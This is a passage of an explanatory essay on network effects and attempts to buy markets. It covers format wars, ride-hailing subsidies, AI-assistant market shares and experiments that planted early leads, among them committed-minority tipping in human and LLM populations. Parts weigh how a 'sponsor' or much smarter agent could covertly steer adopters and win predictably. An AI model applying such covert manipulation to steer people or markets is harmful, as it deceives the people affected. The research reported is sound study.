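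When both firms are patient, the winner is easier to predict here, but the worse product also wins more often. Halaburda and colleagues show that if A is better in fewer than a quarter of rounds and the firms are patient enough, A can lose the market even in a round when it is focal and has the better product. A firm with a good reputation for future products can therefore win with a worse product now.

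An incumbent can keep the market without making much money from it. Suppose that the platforms are equally good, being on the same platform as other adopters is worth 10 points, and new entrants arrive in every round. An incumbent facing a single round would charge 10. If there are many rounds and the discount factor δ is 0.9, each entrant will price up to 9 points below cost to become the next incumbent, so the current incumbent can charge only 1. Charging 1 in every round is worth 10 in total, the same as charging 10 in a single round. An analyst who assumed a price of 10 in every round would calculate a total of 100.

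Biglaiser and Crémer prove that the incumbent's total profit equals a single round's profit when users are alike or differ little. When users differ more, the incumbent makes more than that, but always less than if it earned a single round's profit in every round. In the published version, *The Value of Incumbency When Platforms Face Heterogeneous Customers* (2020), Biglaiser and Crémer conclude that economists who study only one round generally exaggerate what incumbency is worth.

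### Adopters who look ahead, or who distrust the agent

Far-sighted adopters can sometimes escape a bad focal option without help. Suppose ten users of the 25-euro service each decide once, publicly and in turn. The tenth will move if the first nine have moved. The ninth knows this and will move if the first eight have, and so on back to the first, who moves knowing that the rest will follow. Farrell and Klemperer say that such a sequence removes the worst coordination traps, provided that "one trusts long chains of backward induction". But if each of the nine later users has an independent 5% chance of breaking the chain, all nine follow only 63% of the time.

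Looking ahead can also keep users on their current platform. In *Migration between Platforms* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2020), users get chances to move to an entrant at random times and can turn one down to wait for another. Early movers spend time on a nearly empty platform, so users may prefer to wait until others have joined. If they all wait, nobody moves. The entrant therefore has to reward early movers in particular or make its offer expire.

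A far-sighted user may also want compensation for the power that switching would give the new supplier. Halaburda and colleagues show this by replacing the network effect with a switching cost, and the crowd with a single user who looks ahead and whose choice determines which firm has the advantage in the next round. With a switching cost of 10 and δ = 0.9, B wins whenever it is more than 1 point better, and the worse firm can no longer win just because it is expected to. At δ = 0.5, B needs a lead of 5 points, whereas any lead was enough with short-sighted users and a network effect. The user knows that B will exploit the cost of leaving, and so holds out for a better product before moving.

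An agent that plans much further ahead than its adopters may face suspicion instead of this kind of calculation. Adopters who know that the other side understands the consequences of a deal better than they do have reason to wonder why it is offering the deal. They would have to trust the newcomer's guarantee of 3 euros, for example, because a user who expects nobody else to move loses 2 euros by moving, before any compensation. She accepts only if she thinks the chance of being paid is above two in three. If she and everyone else put it at 60%, they can all stay with the more expensive service, even if the newcomer has the money and would have kept its word. A guarantee of 4 euros would persuade them, because the chance would only have to be above one in two, unless the larger promise made them more doubtful.

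## 2006 to 2026: attempts to buy a market

Companies that tried to win markets with network effects after 2000 knew the history of Betamax, and many had a lot of money. Their contests show how subsidies work when rivals respond, adopters hesitate and nobody knows the payoffs in advance.

### Blu-ray against HD DVD

High-definition films needed a disc that held more than a DVD, and by 2006 two incompatible formats were competing. Sony and its partners backed Blu-ray, while Toshiba and Microsoft backed HD DVD. Buyers wanted the player with the most films and studios wanted the format with the most players, so a format that led in either could gain in the other. According to a teaching case from WDI Publishing, Sony's executives knew the Betamax story well and did not want to repeat it.

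Sony put a Blu-ray drive into the PlayStation 3, the games console it launched in November 2006. Fortt (2006) published an estimate by the research firm iSuppli that the cheaper version cost $806 to make and sold for $499, a loss of $307. The loss on the more expensive version was $241. The Blu-ray drive alone cost $125. *PS4 costs $381 to make, according to hardware teardown* (2013) reports that Sony lost $3.5 billion on the console in 2007 and 2008. This figure overstates what Sony paid to promote Blu-ray, because Sony also wanted the console to sell games.

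HD DVD reached the shops first, and its players were cheaper, but the PlayStation gave Blu-ray the lead. In March 2007, HD DVD's backers conceded that Blu-ray was outselling them, mainly because of the console. By April, Blu-ray had 70% of the high-definition film market, according to IT Pro's *The HD DVD vs Blu-Ray format war timeline*.

HD DVD's backers responded by paying for films and cutting prices. In August 2007 Paramount and DreamWorks committed to HD DVD, reportedly for $50 million and $100 million. Together, the two payments were about what a million Blu-ray drives cost Sony. By November, rebates had brought Toshiba's players down to $100, according to ABC News' *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray Disc*. Computerworld reports that Blu-ray's backers also paid studios.

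In September 2007, analysts still expected the format war to last at least another year. On 4 January 2008, Warner Bros. said it would release high-definition films only on Blu-ray. Warner was Hollywood's biggest seller of DVDs, with 18 to 20% of American sales according to Reuters' *Warner Bros. to Back Blu-ray DVD Format Exclusively* (2008). That day, the Los Angeles Times' *Warner Bros. joins Blu-ray* (2008) said HD DVD might still last a long time if Paramount kept producing hits. But Netflix and the retailer Best Buy announced on 11 February that they would phase out HD DVD, and Toshiba abandoned the format before the month ended.

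Warner Bros. (2008) cited consumer demand when it announced its choice of Blu-ray. Fortt (2008), in *Warner*, reported that the studio also complained that the format war was hurting film sales. Filmdetail repeats an unconfirmed rumour that the HD DVD side had offered Warner about $250 million, and eldavojohn, in *Sony Paid Warner Bros. $400 Million to Go Blu-Ray?*, passes on speculation, also unconfirmed, about a larger payment from Sony.

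Den Uijl and de Vries (2013), in *Pushing technological progress by strategic manoeuvring*, conclude that the console and the support of other companies, rather than consumers, decided the contest. Christ and Slowak (2009), in *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD Is Not VHS vs. Betamax*, offer a reason: consumers who can't judge which technology is better wait for one to become dominant, so the suppliers have to settle the matter among themselves.

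In Arthur's random walk, each of many small buyers moves the lead by one, whereas Warner moved almost a fifth of the market at once. A sponsor can more easily win over one large adopter than a million small ones, but an outsider then has to guess what a single company will decide. There were good reasons to bet on Blu-ray in the autumn of 2007, but the bet was not safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a view that HD DVD might have won if Toshiba had paid to put its drive into Microsoft's Xbox 360 (reproduced in DV Info Net, 2008).

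### Uber against Didi

A ride-hailing app is more useful to passengers when it has more drivers nearby, and drivers earn more when it has more passengers. In China, Uber and its local rival Didi both subsidized drivers and gave passengers cash back to start this cycle.

In February 2016 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that Uber was losing more than $1 billion a year in China against a rival that was "buying up market share", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber loses $1 billion a year competing in China*. But he also said that Uber's share of the Chinese market had grown from 1% to more than 30% during 2015.

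Observers disagreed about Uber's prospects in China. The Drive's *Uber's Losing $1 Billion a Year in China* said that spending a couple of billion dollars to become established looked like a reasonable plan. Cendrowski (2016), in *Uber Has a Very Rich Enemy in China*, pointed to Didi's wealth. The internet companies Alibaba and Tencent backed Didi, and Business Insider's *Here's why Uber is losing the game in China* adds that Didi raised about $2 billion in one round and another $1 billion from Apple.

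Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in August 2016, after losing more than $2 billion in two years. Fortune (2016) reported at the time that Didi's subsidies and losses had also exceeded $1 billion a year and that Uber had never closed the gap in market share. A week after the sale, a commentator who had called Uber poorly placed in March wrote in Fortune (2016) that he was not surprised.

Uber still left China with a 20% stake in Didi and a $1 billion investment from Didi. The deal valued the combined Chinese business at $35 billion, so the stake was worth about $7 billion on paper. If that valuation was roughly right, Uber came out ahead even though it failed to win the market, because its spending had made it a rival that Didi would pay to remove. This is the reverse of the case in which an owner wins the market but pays too much for it.

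### Microsoft's phones

Phone buyers want a phone that runs their apps, and developers want to write for the phones people own. Microsoft had money and, according to The Register (2015), a high-quality operating system when it entered this market, but Apple's iPhone and Google's Android already had the buyers and the developers.

Microsoft paid some developers to bring popular apps to its phones. In April 2014 it completed its largest move, the purchase of Nokia's phone business for $7.2 billion. A year later it announced tools that would let developers convert iPhone apps, along with software for running Android apps. In July 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion, more than it had paid for Nokia's business, and set aside up to $850 million to cut another 7,800 jobs (Fortune, 2015). Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would no longer try to grow "a standalone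 phone business" (iClarified, *Microsoft to Write Off $7.6 Billion From Nokia Acquisition, Cut 7,800 Jobs*, 2015).

Some analysts had expected the purchase to revive Nokia's phone business, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft slashes 7,800 jobs from its phone business*. Microsoft had also expected more, and admitted in its annual report to regulators that the business had missed internal sales targets, as Kniskern (2019) reported in *SEC filing*.

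Microsoft spent heavily, but little of the money subsidized adopters. The $7.2 billion went to Nokia, which changed who owned the phone business without giving anyone a new reason to buy a phone or write an app for one. In early 2015 Microsoft's costs exceeded its phone revenue by only about 12 cents a phone, according to Digital Trends, whereas Sony had lost at least $241 on each early PlayStation 3. Microsoft's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a much larger subsidy to buyers and developers would have worked. That subsidy would have had to be far larger than an early sponsor's, because Apple and Google were already so far ahead.

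### AI assistants

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all have free versions, and most users don't pay. In August 2026 nearly half of American consumers used AI, but only 4.5% had a paid personal subscription to any of the three, according to a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, summarised in NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*. Subscribers, advertisers, investors and the companies' other businesses have to cover the cost of serving everyone else. OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users in early 2026.

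ChatGPT had a large head start, and analytics firms differ on how much of it remains. The table gives percentage shares from three of them.

| Firm and measure | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, website visits | October 2025 | 71.8 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Similarweb, website visits | September 2026 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 9.6 |
| Sensor Tower, monthly users | May 2026 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 10.3 |
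| Graphite, visits to six services | July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The Similarweb figures come from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), which notes that they cover only browser visits, not mobile apps or assistants built into other products. Sensor Tower's come from EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution*. Graphite's count, in Playtech's *ChatGPT își revine spectaculos și atrage peste 81% din traficul chatboturilor AI*, also uses Similarweb data but gives ChatGPT 61 billion visits in September, while Infobae gives it 5.9 billion. The two cannot be measuring the same thing. A 2025 prediction that ChatGPT would keep two thirds of the market would now be right or wrong depending on the measure.

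Reports about ChatGPT also changed direction within months. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that more consumers were choosing Gemini. By autumn, Graphite had found that ChatGPT was growing again after about seven months of stagnation, with record visits in September.

If the Similarweb and Sensor Tower figures are roughly right, a share of more than 70% did not lock the market in. Google could promote Gemini through products that people already used, much as the delivery companies in Chen's study could draw on their other businesses. The company with the most capable model also changed repeatedly. Users moved for reasons unrelated to price or quality, too. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* reports that more people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI announced a partnership with the US Department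 of Defense in February 2026. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app store after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

### A standard that its owner gave away

Anthropic took the opposite approach with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools. Anthropic released it as open source in late 2024 so that anyone, including competitors, could use it for free. A year later, more than 10,000 public servers offered such connections, according to Docker (2025). GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* says MCP grew quickly because it was open from the beginning.

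In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the supporters. The Stack reports that eight companies each paid $350,000 for a say in the foundation's direction and budget. The total of $2.8 million is less than a thousandth of what Sony lost on its console in two years.

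This is close to the free licensing that Economides analysed. Openness reassured adopters that Anthropic would not raise the price once they depended on the standard. Openness also suited a company with a small share of the market. If toolmakers had to write a separate connection for each assistant, they would probably start with the one that had the most users, but a tool built for MCP can work with both Claude and ChatGPT.

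But Anthropic cannot charge for the protocol or shut competitors out of it. Claude's share of visits rose about fourfold between October 2025 and September 2026, but nobody has worked out whether MCP contributed. A sponsor that gives up ownership to secure adoption gains a market for its design but still has to compete for everything else.

### Why the money did not settle the matter

The obvious obstacle to buying the Chinese ride-hailing market was a rival that could spend as much. Uber and Didi each lost about $1 billion a year, and neither was making a profit in China when they agreed to stop spending like this. As in the three-buyer contest, looking ahead gave neither firm an advantage over a rival that did the same.

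Weak or local network effects also limit what a subsidy can buy. A thousand more drivers in Chengdu do nothing for a passenger in Beijing, so a ride-hailing company has to win each city separately. Once the wait in a city is down to a few minutes, more drivers add little. *Reconsideration of the Winner-Take-All Hypothesis* argues that if customers are influenced mainly by people they know, some groups may adopt a technology that is behind in the market as a whole. The number of strangers using the same AI assistant hardly matters to someone drafting a letter with it. More users may still improve the product by paying for better models, but that benefit is less direct than being able to reach more people by telephone.

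People may also use several services at once. Suppose that being on the same service as everyone else is worth 10 points, and that a new service with no users offers a feature worth 4. A person who can use only one service stays with the old one, because moving alone would gain 4 points and lose 10. If using both is an inconvenience of only 1 point, the same person gains 3 points by adding the new service. Once most people use both, the older service's user base no longer gives it an advantage, because most of the same people are on the new one.

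This also makes a subsidy less valuable. A passenger with two ride-hailing apps can compare fares before every trip, so a discount may win one trip without making the passenger loyal. EMARKETER compares how people switch between AI assistants to how they use video streaming.

Market shares are also harder to interpret when people use several services. Sensor Tower's figures for May 2026 are 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each figure by the service's market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which suggests that the firm adds up the users of all services and so counts a person with two assistants twice. If a hundred people all use ChatGPT and fifty of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share on this measure falls from 100% to 67%, even though it has lost no users.

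Governments can intervene at any stage. In July 2007 the European Commission was looking into why so many studios had chosen Blu-ray over HD DVD, but the contest ended the following February, before any ruling could have affected it. A few days before Uber's sale to Didi, China published national ride-hailing rules that barred companies from pricing below cost to push out competitors. Both companies had been losing heavily long before that, so the rules cannot explain the whole retreat, but they threatened each company's main tactic. A government could also require rival products to work together, which can keep any one of them from taking the whole market.

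Microsoft's case was different because network effects in phones were strong and already benefited Apple and Google. Spending before a market tips is hard to compare with spending afterwards, even when the totals look similar.

### Studies that include the losers

Blu-ray and Didi both won after heavy spending, but their losing rivals, Toshiba and Uber, also spent heavily. Studying only the winners can therefore make heavy spending look more effective than it is. If both sides subsidised adopters in a hundred contests, and each side had an even chance of winning, all hundred winners would have used subsidies, but so would all hundred losers.

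Research on being first to market had this problem because it relied on databases of surviving firms, many of which described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead looked for the first firm to sell in each product category, using articles and books written while the category was developing. To illustrate the difference, they cite a financial magazine that in 1965 called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

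The pioneer could be identified in 36 categories. The "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market first began to grow quickly, entered on average 13 years after the pioneers.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand later failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | More than half |

Leaving out the failures nearly doubles the pioneers' average share, from 10% to 19%. Studies of survivors had found about 30%. Golder and Tellis's sample also favored pioneers, because it included seven categories with famous ones, such as the telephone and cola. In the 17 recent consumer categories that they had not picked for a famous pioneer or a long-lasting leader, 53% of pioneers failed.

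By their broad definition, a brand fails when sales under its original name end. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) objected that many young companies disappear because their owners sell at a profit. Uber's Chinese business would count as a failure by this definition, however much Uber's stake in Didi was worth. The sample also leaves out product categories that never caught on, and including them would make the pioneers' record worse.

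Many of the 36 categories, such as chewing gum and laundry detergent, have little to do with network effects. *First in, First out?* examines 45 office products and household durables and finds that stronger network effects shorten a pioneer's survival on average, but tend to lengthen it for radically new or technologically intense products. Wang, Chen and Xie (2009), in *Survival in Markets with Network Effects*, add that the result depends on whether products are compatible with rivals' versions and with earlier generations. An agent that wants to exploit network effects may therefore do better by letting somebody else test the market.

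Other research suggests that winners are less arbitrary than Arthur's evenly matched model implies. A study of software markets by Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj found that better products generally win after a short delay, and Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, finds its evidence compelling. *Technology Success and Failure in Winner-Take-All Markets* (2002) reports that a technology's likely outcome can be predicted from its installed base, the supply of complementary goods, the date of entry and the firm's approach to learning. An outsider who could measure these factors early enough would predict winners better than chance. But a model fitted to finished contests may do worse on new ones, and rivals can change several of these factors.

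The best evidence in these studies that a lead lasts is that only 8% of the early leaders failed. But a company with a better product or better managers is more likely both to take the lead and to keep it, so a sponsor can't infer from their success what a purchased lead would be worth. Finding that out would require giving the lead to an option chosen at random and observing what later adopters do.

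## 2008 to 2025: experiments that plant an early lead

Researchers have planted early leads in several experiments, using songs, comments and names instead of consoles and phones. They chose which ones got the lead at random or without regard to merit.

### A song chart turned upside down

*Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006) found that the success of unknown songs became more unequal and harder to predict when listeners could see what others had downloaded. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts used the same kind of website, with 12,207 participants, to give songs false popularity. After true download counts had built up, they showed some of the later listeners the counts in reverse order, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Other listeners still saw the true counts.

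For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversed chart as a whole did not last, partly because the very best songs climbed back. Listeners who saw the reversed chart also downloaded fewer songs in total.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation based on the earlier song data. Listeners first decide which songs to try and then whether to download them, and the paper finds that other people's choices affect only the first decision. Suppose that 100 people try the song at the top of the chart and 30 try a better song at the bottom. If 20% of those who try the top song download it and 50% of those who try the bottom song do, the top song gets 20 downloads and the bottom song gets 15, so the false lead grows. If 70% download the bottom song instead, it gets 21 and starts to catch up. The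 lead therefore protects a song only from rivals that are not too much better.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a second way the better option can recover after falling behind. If enough people ignore the popularity chart and choose what they think is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may come back from a small minority share.

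In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) used data from the 2006 experiment to derive a rule for identifying the eventual winner early on. They tested it on similar data that they had not used to build it, and they call it imperfect but of considerable practical use. The rule requires data from a contest that has already begun, so it gives nobody a predictable advantage at the start, but a sponsor watching the market could use it to decide which option to back.

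### One vote or one donation

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether a much smaller push has a lasting effect, using a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave each new comment one false up-vote, one false down-vote, or no false vote.

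The false up-vote made readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. If one reader in twenty would normally vote for a comment, about one in fifteen would do so after the false up-vote. The size of the effect varied by topic.

According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it attracted even more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting it. The down-voted comments ended up slightly above the untouched ones, by a margin that could be due to chance. On this site, then, somebody could use a single vote to promote a comment but not to lower a rival's.

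van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave random early successes on four websites. The table shows three of them, with the share of cases that later got at least one more success of the same kind from somebody else. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) gives the figures for Epinions and Change.org.

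| Website | Sample | Gift to a random part of the sample | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (fundraising) | 200 new projects with no donors | A small part of the funding goal | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new, unrated reviews that the researchers judged very helpful | One "very helpful" rating | 77% | 90% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 early petitions | Twelve signatures | 52% | 66% |

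The fourth site was Wikipedia, where editors give each other awards for good work. The researchers took 521 editors from the most productive 1% and gave an award to a random subset. Three months later, the recipients still had more awards from other people than their equally productive peers.

All these figures are averages, and an average can rise a long way without determining which project wins. If we paired a Kickstarter project that received the gift with one that didn't, only the first would attract further money in 43% of pairs, only the second in 12%, and both or neither in 46%. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) If a coin toss settled the ties, the project with the gift would come out ahead about two times in three, so the gift gives a predictable advantage but leaves a great deal to chance.

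The gift mostly helped projects get started. Projects that received it averaged 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for those that didn't. The gap was much smaller among projects that attracted any further money, which averaged about 3.6 later donations with the gift and 2.8 without it. On Epinions, reviews that received the gift averaged 14.9 later positive ratings after two weeks, compared with 11.4 for the others.

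### Four donations instead of one

If one donation nearly doubles a project's chances of attracting another, a rich sponsor might hope to guarantee success by giving more. In a second Kickstarter experiment, van de Rijt and colleagues divided projects with goals of up to $5,000 into three groups. One group got nothing, one got 1% of its goal (at most $50) from a single donor, and one got 4% (at most $200) from four donors.

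| Planted donations | Projects that then attracted other donors |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One | 74% |
| Four | 87% |

The first donation added 42 percentage points, and the next three together added 13, a gain too small for the researchers to rule out chance. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because no group can go above 100%. But the pattern also holds for odds, which have no ceiling. The first donation multiplied the odds of attracting another donor by six, and the next three together by a little over two. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports a similar result from Epinions, where four planted ratings had little more effect than one.

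The evidence from petitions is less clear. The 2014 experiment found that planted signatures had no significant effect on how fast people signed. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. More planted signatures brought more real ones across the whole range, but the effect was small. The researchers conclude that the popularity counts on such sites may play only a minor part in whether a campaign succeeds.

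The planted leads also did not compound. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* observes that in the 2014 experiments a gift multiplied the recipient's later rate of success by a factor that stayed roughly constant. It compares this with a European grant competition in which researchers who just made the cut won about twice as much in later rounds as those who just missed it. The gap keeps growing in absolute terms, but the ratio stays near two.

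The paper names Pólya's urn, a standard model of reinforcement, as one process with this property. The urn starts with one red ball and one white. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The table shows the effect of adding extra red balls at different stages.

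| Balls in the urn when the draws begin | Average final share of red | Chance that red ends with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white | 50% | 50% |
| 2 red, 1 white | 67% | 75% |
| 5 red, 1 white | 83% | 97% |
| 11 red, 10 white | 52% | 59% |

One extra red ball at the start adds 17 points to red's average share, and adding another 17 points takes three more red balls. In an urn that already holds ten balls of each colour, one extra red ball barely changes that share. In Arthur's random walk, each extra adoption before the barrier adds the same five points to the chance of winning.

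Van de Rijt and colleagues similarly think that deliberately manipulating these sites will mostly help people who could not get any initial success otherwise, and will do less for campaigns that already have some support. They also doubt that cumulative advantage can produce extreme inequality unless the competitors already differ in quality or position.

### A quarter of the group

The people on these websites did not need to agree with each other. A listener can enjoy a song nobody else likes, and the chart matters to her only as a hint about quality, which she can check by listening. With network effects, by contrast, the only thing to discover may be what other people will choose.

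In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each group split into random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face on the screen. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Participants did not know how large their group was and saw only their own results. Every group soon settled on one name.

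The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name, whatever happened. Such people are called a committed minority. The size of the minority varied between groups, and the comparison was between five groups in which it was below 25% and five in which it was 25% or more:

- Below 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name in the last round. The largest minority that failed was 21%.
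- With 25 to 27%, between 72% and all of the ordinary members had switched by the end.
- With 31%, every ordinary member switched.

In one pair of groups, the group with a single extra confederate succeeded and the other failed. One person is about 4% of a group of 24, so the experiment could not have located the threshold much more precisely than between 21% and 25%.

A simple version of their model shows how such a threshold arises. Each ordinary member remembers the names that the last 12 partners used and types the more common one, choosing at random if they are tied. Suppose 25% of a large group is committed to the new name. By chance, about 3.4% of the ordinary members will have recently met mostly committed members, and they switch. Now 27.6% of all partners use the new name, which raises the share of ordinary members who have switched to 5.4%, then to 6.8%, until nearly everyone has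 switched. If only 24% of the group is committed, the process stops when about 7.5% of the ordinary members have switched. The tipping point in this version is slightly above 24%, and Centola and colleagues calculate 24.3% for large populations.

Here, enlarging the minority has no visible effect until it passes a threshold, and then the whole group switches. This is much closer to Arthur's lock-in than the website results are, and it looks like the predictable advantage a sponsor would want. All five groups with a large enough minority switched, but five is a small sample. If the true success rate were only 55%, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

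### Does the threshold hold elsewhere?

Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. In the simple version of their model above, the threshold rises from about 17% if people remember five partners to about 35% if they remember 51. Earlier theoretical work had suggested 10%, and observers of women's representation in corporate leadership had proposed 30 to 40%. A sponsor who measured 25% in one group and sent the same share of confederates into a group with longer memories would fall short of the threshold and gain nothing from them.

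Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar test on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They tested three models from Meta's Llama family and one version of Claude, in groups of 24 copies of the same model. Two copies at a time each chose a letter of the alphabet and scored points if their letters matched. Each copy got a record of its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

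With ten letters to choose from, every group agreed on one letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model, but some letters won more often than others. When there were only two letters, the copies had no preference in their first round, but by the third they had begun to favour one. With M and Q, for example, copies chose M 85% of the time after a certain mixed record of two rounds, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same record with the letters exchanged. M therefore won more often.

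The researchers then took groups that had settled on one letter and added copies that always chose the other. As in the human groups, the whole population switched once the minority was large enough. But overturning a favoured letter took a larger minority than overturning a less favoured one, and the difference varied widely from model to model. The simple majority rule would give the same threshold for both, because it treats all letters alike. Nobody could have learned which letter was harder to dislodge by testing the models one at a time before they interacted.

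Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have recognised the game from their training texts and reproduced the known result, rather than working anything out among themselves. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination from training data cannot alone explain what they observed, and point out that the dynamics differ between models. The objection applies more to the finding that the models reach agreement, which textbooks describe, than to the finding that M is harder to overturn than Q, which no textbook is likely to contain. It is still a good reason not to treat these results as evidence about people.

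Three papers from 2026 take up the question of what moves the threshold:

- *Indirect tipping* (2026) estimates a separate threshold for each model and each pair of conventions, and studies populations of 100 to 10,000 copies.
- *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs each minority size 200 times and defines the threshold as the size at which the population switches half of the time. It also compares minorities placed at the best-connected points of a network with minorities placed at random or at the edges.
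- *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) uses simple simulated agents, because its authors consider simulations with language models still unreliable. It cites experiments from 2021 by Andreoni and colleagues, who showed that measurable features of a population can predict where its tipping point lies.

The result of Andreoni and colleagues matters most for a sponsor. One group's threshold may not apply to another, but somebody who can measure the new group may still be able to predict its threshold.

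*Indirect tipping* also finds that, even below the threshold, a larger committed minority lets the population move to the new convention from a wider range of starting points. In the simple model with 12 remembered partners, a group without a committed minority tips only if something temporarily converts half of its members. If 20% are committed, temporarily converting a quarter of the others is enough. A sponsor could therefore combine a small permanent group with a short campaign.

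### What if somebody pushes back?

Nobody in these experiments was trying to stop the researchers. No record company restored the true song chart, and no rival fundraiser answered a planted donation with a larger one. The closest thing to resistance came from readers who corrected false down-votes, which was enough to cancel the votes' effect.

The convention game suggests what an organised defence could do. Suppose some members of the group, the defenders, are as committed to the old name as the confederates, the attackers, are to the new one. In the simple model, if defenders make up 10% of the group, the share of attackers needed rises from 24% to between 25 and 26%. If defenders make up 25%, it rises to about 29%. A defender must therefore commit many people to raise the threshold slightly, but an attacker who commits the same number will fail.

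Rivals on the websites could copy the tactic. Van de Rijt and colleagues, quoted in Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014), warn that companies might start to sell early loans, good reviews and endorsements for roughly what the later benefits are worth. If every new Kickstarter project bought its first donation, that donation would no longer set any project apart. The gap between 39% and 70% measures the effect of a gift when half of the projects do not have one.

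The researchers also hid their interventions from participants. Listeners took the false chart for a real one, and the members of Centola's groups did not know that some of their partners were confederates. A sponsor would have to keep its interference secret for longer, and from people with more reason to look for it. Governments already try to do this. Centola and colleagues mention the "50 Cent Party", whose members the Chinese government pays, according to earlier research, to join online discussions anonymously and steer them towards national pride and away from grievances. Centola's team expects its results to be useful for studying such campaigns, though it did not test one.

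Duncan Watts, who had designed the false song chart with Matthew Salganik, told Yong that the website results might not apply to careers, social trends or financial bubbles, because the sites are "rather simple and special compared to the systems that we really care about". But he understood why researchers use them, since it would be impractical and unethical to hand out early career advantages at random or to publish bad news about the housing market as a test. Technical standards present the same obstacle, and nobody has given a lead to a randomly chosen standard in a market worth billions, with rivals free to respond.

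## 2008 to 2026: the argument that a much smarter agent would win predictably

Some writers on AI think an intelligent enough agent would win even against rivals who are free to respond. Someone playing chess against a modern engine can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. If competition for a market works the same way, an outsider could predict the winner without knowing the winner's plan.

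### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asks what it means to believe that the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays better chess than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he expects the game to end in one of the many possible positions where Kasparov has won. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he knows his friend's destination and trusts him to find the way.

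In a companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes this from randomness. He imagines a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. He could predict the machine's next move about as well as Kasparov's, but the machine would play much worse because it would sometimes make terrible moves. One reader added that an opponent who moves completely at random is also hard to predict, and that each surprising move makes you more confident of beating him. The forecast therefore depends on knowing Kasparov's skill and aims, not on his being unpredictable.

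Some readers found nothing remarkable in this, since a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end. Another reader replied that you can work out where the ball will finish from its odds at each bumper, whereas to predict that Kasparov will win you need to know that he is trying to. Someone else gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which keeps a room at that temperature even though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The example also shows that the agent must be powerful enough, a condition Yudkowsky mentions only in passing. If the winter is too cold for the boiler, the room gets cold however well the thermostat works.

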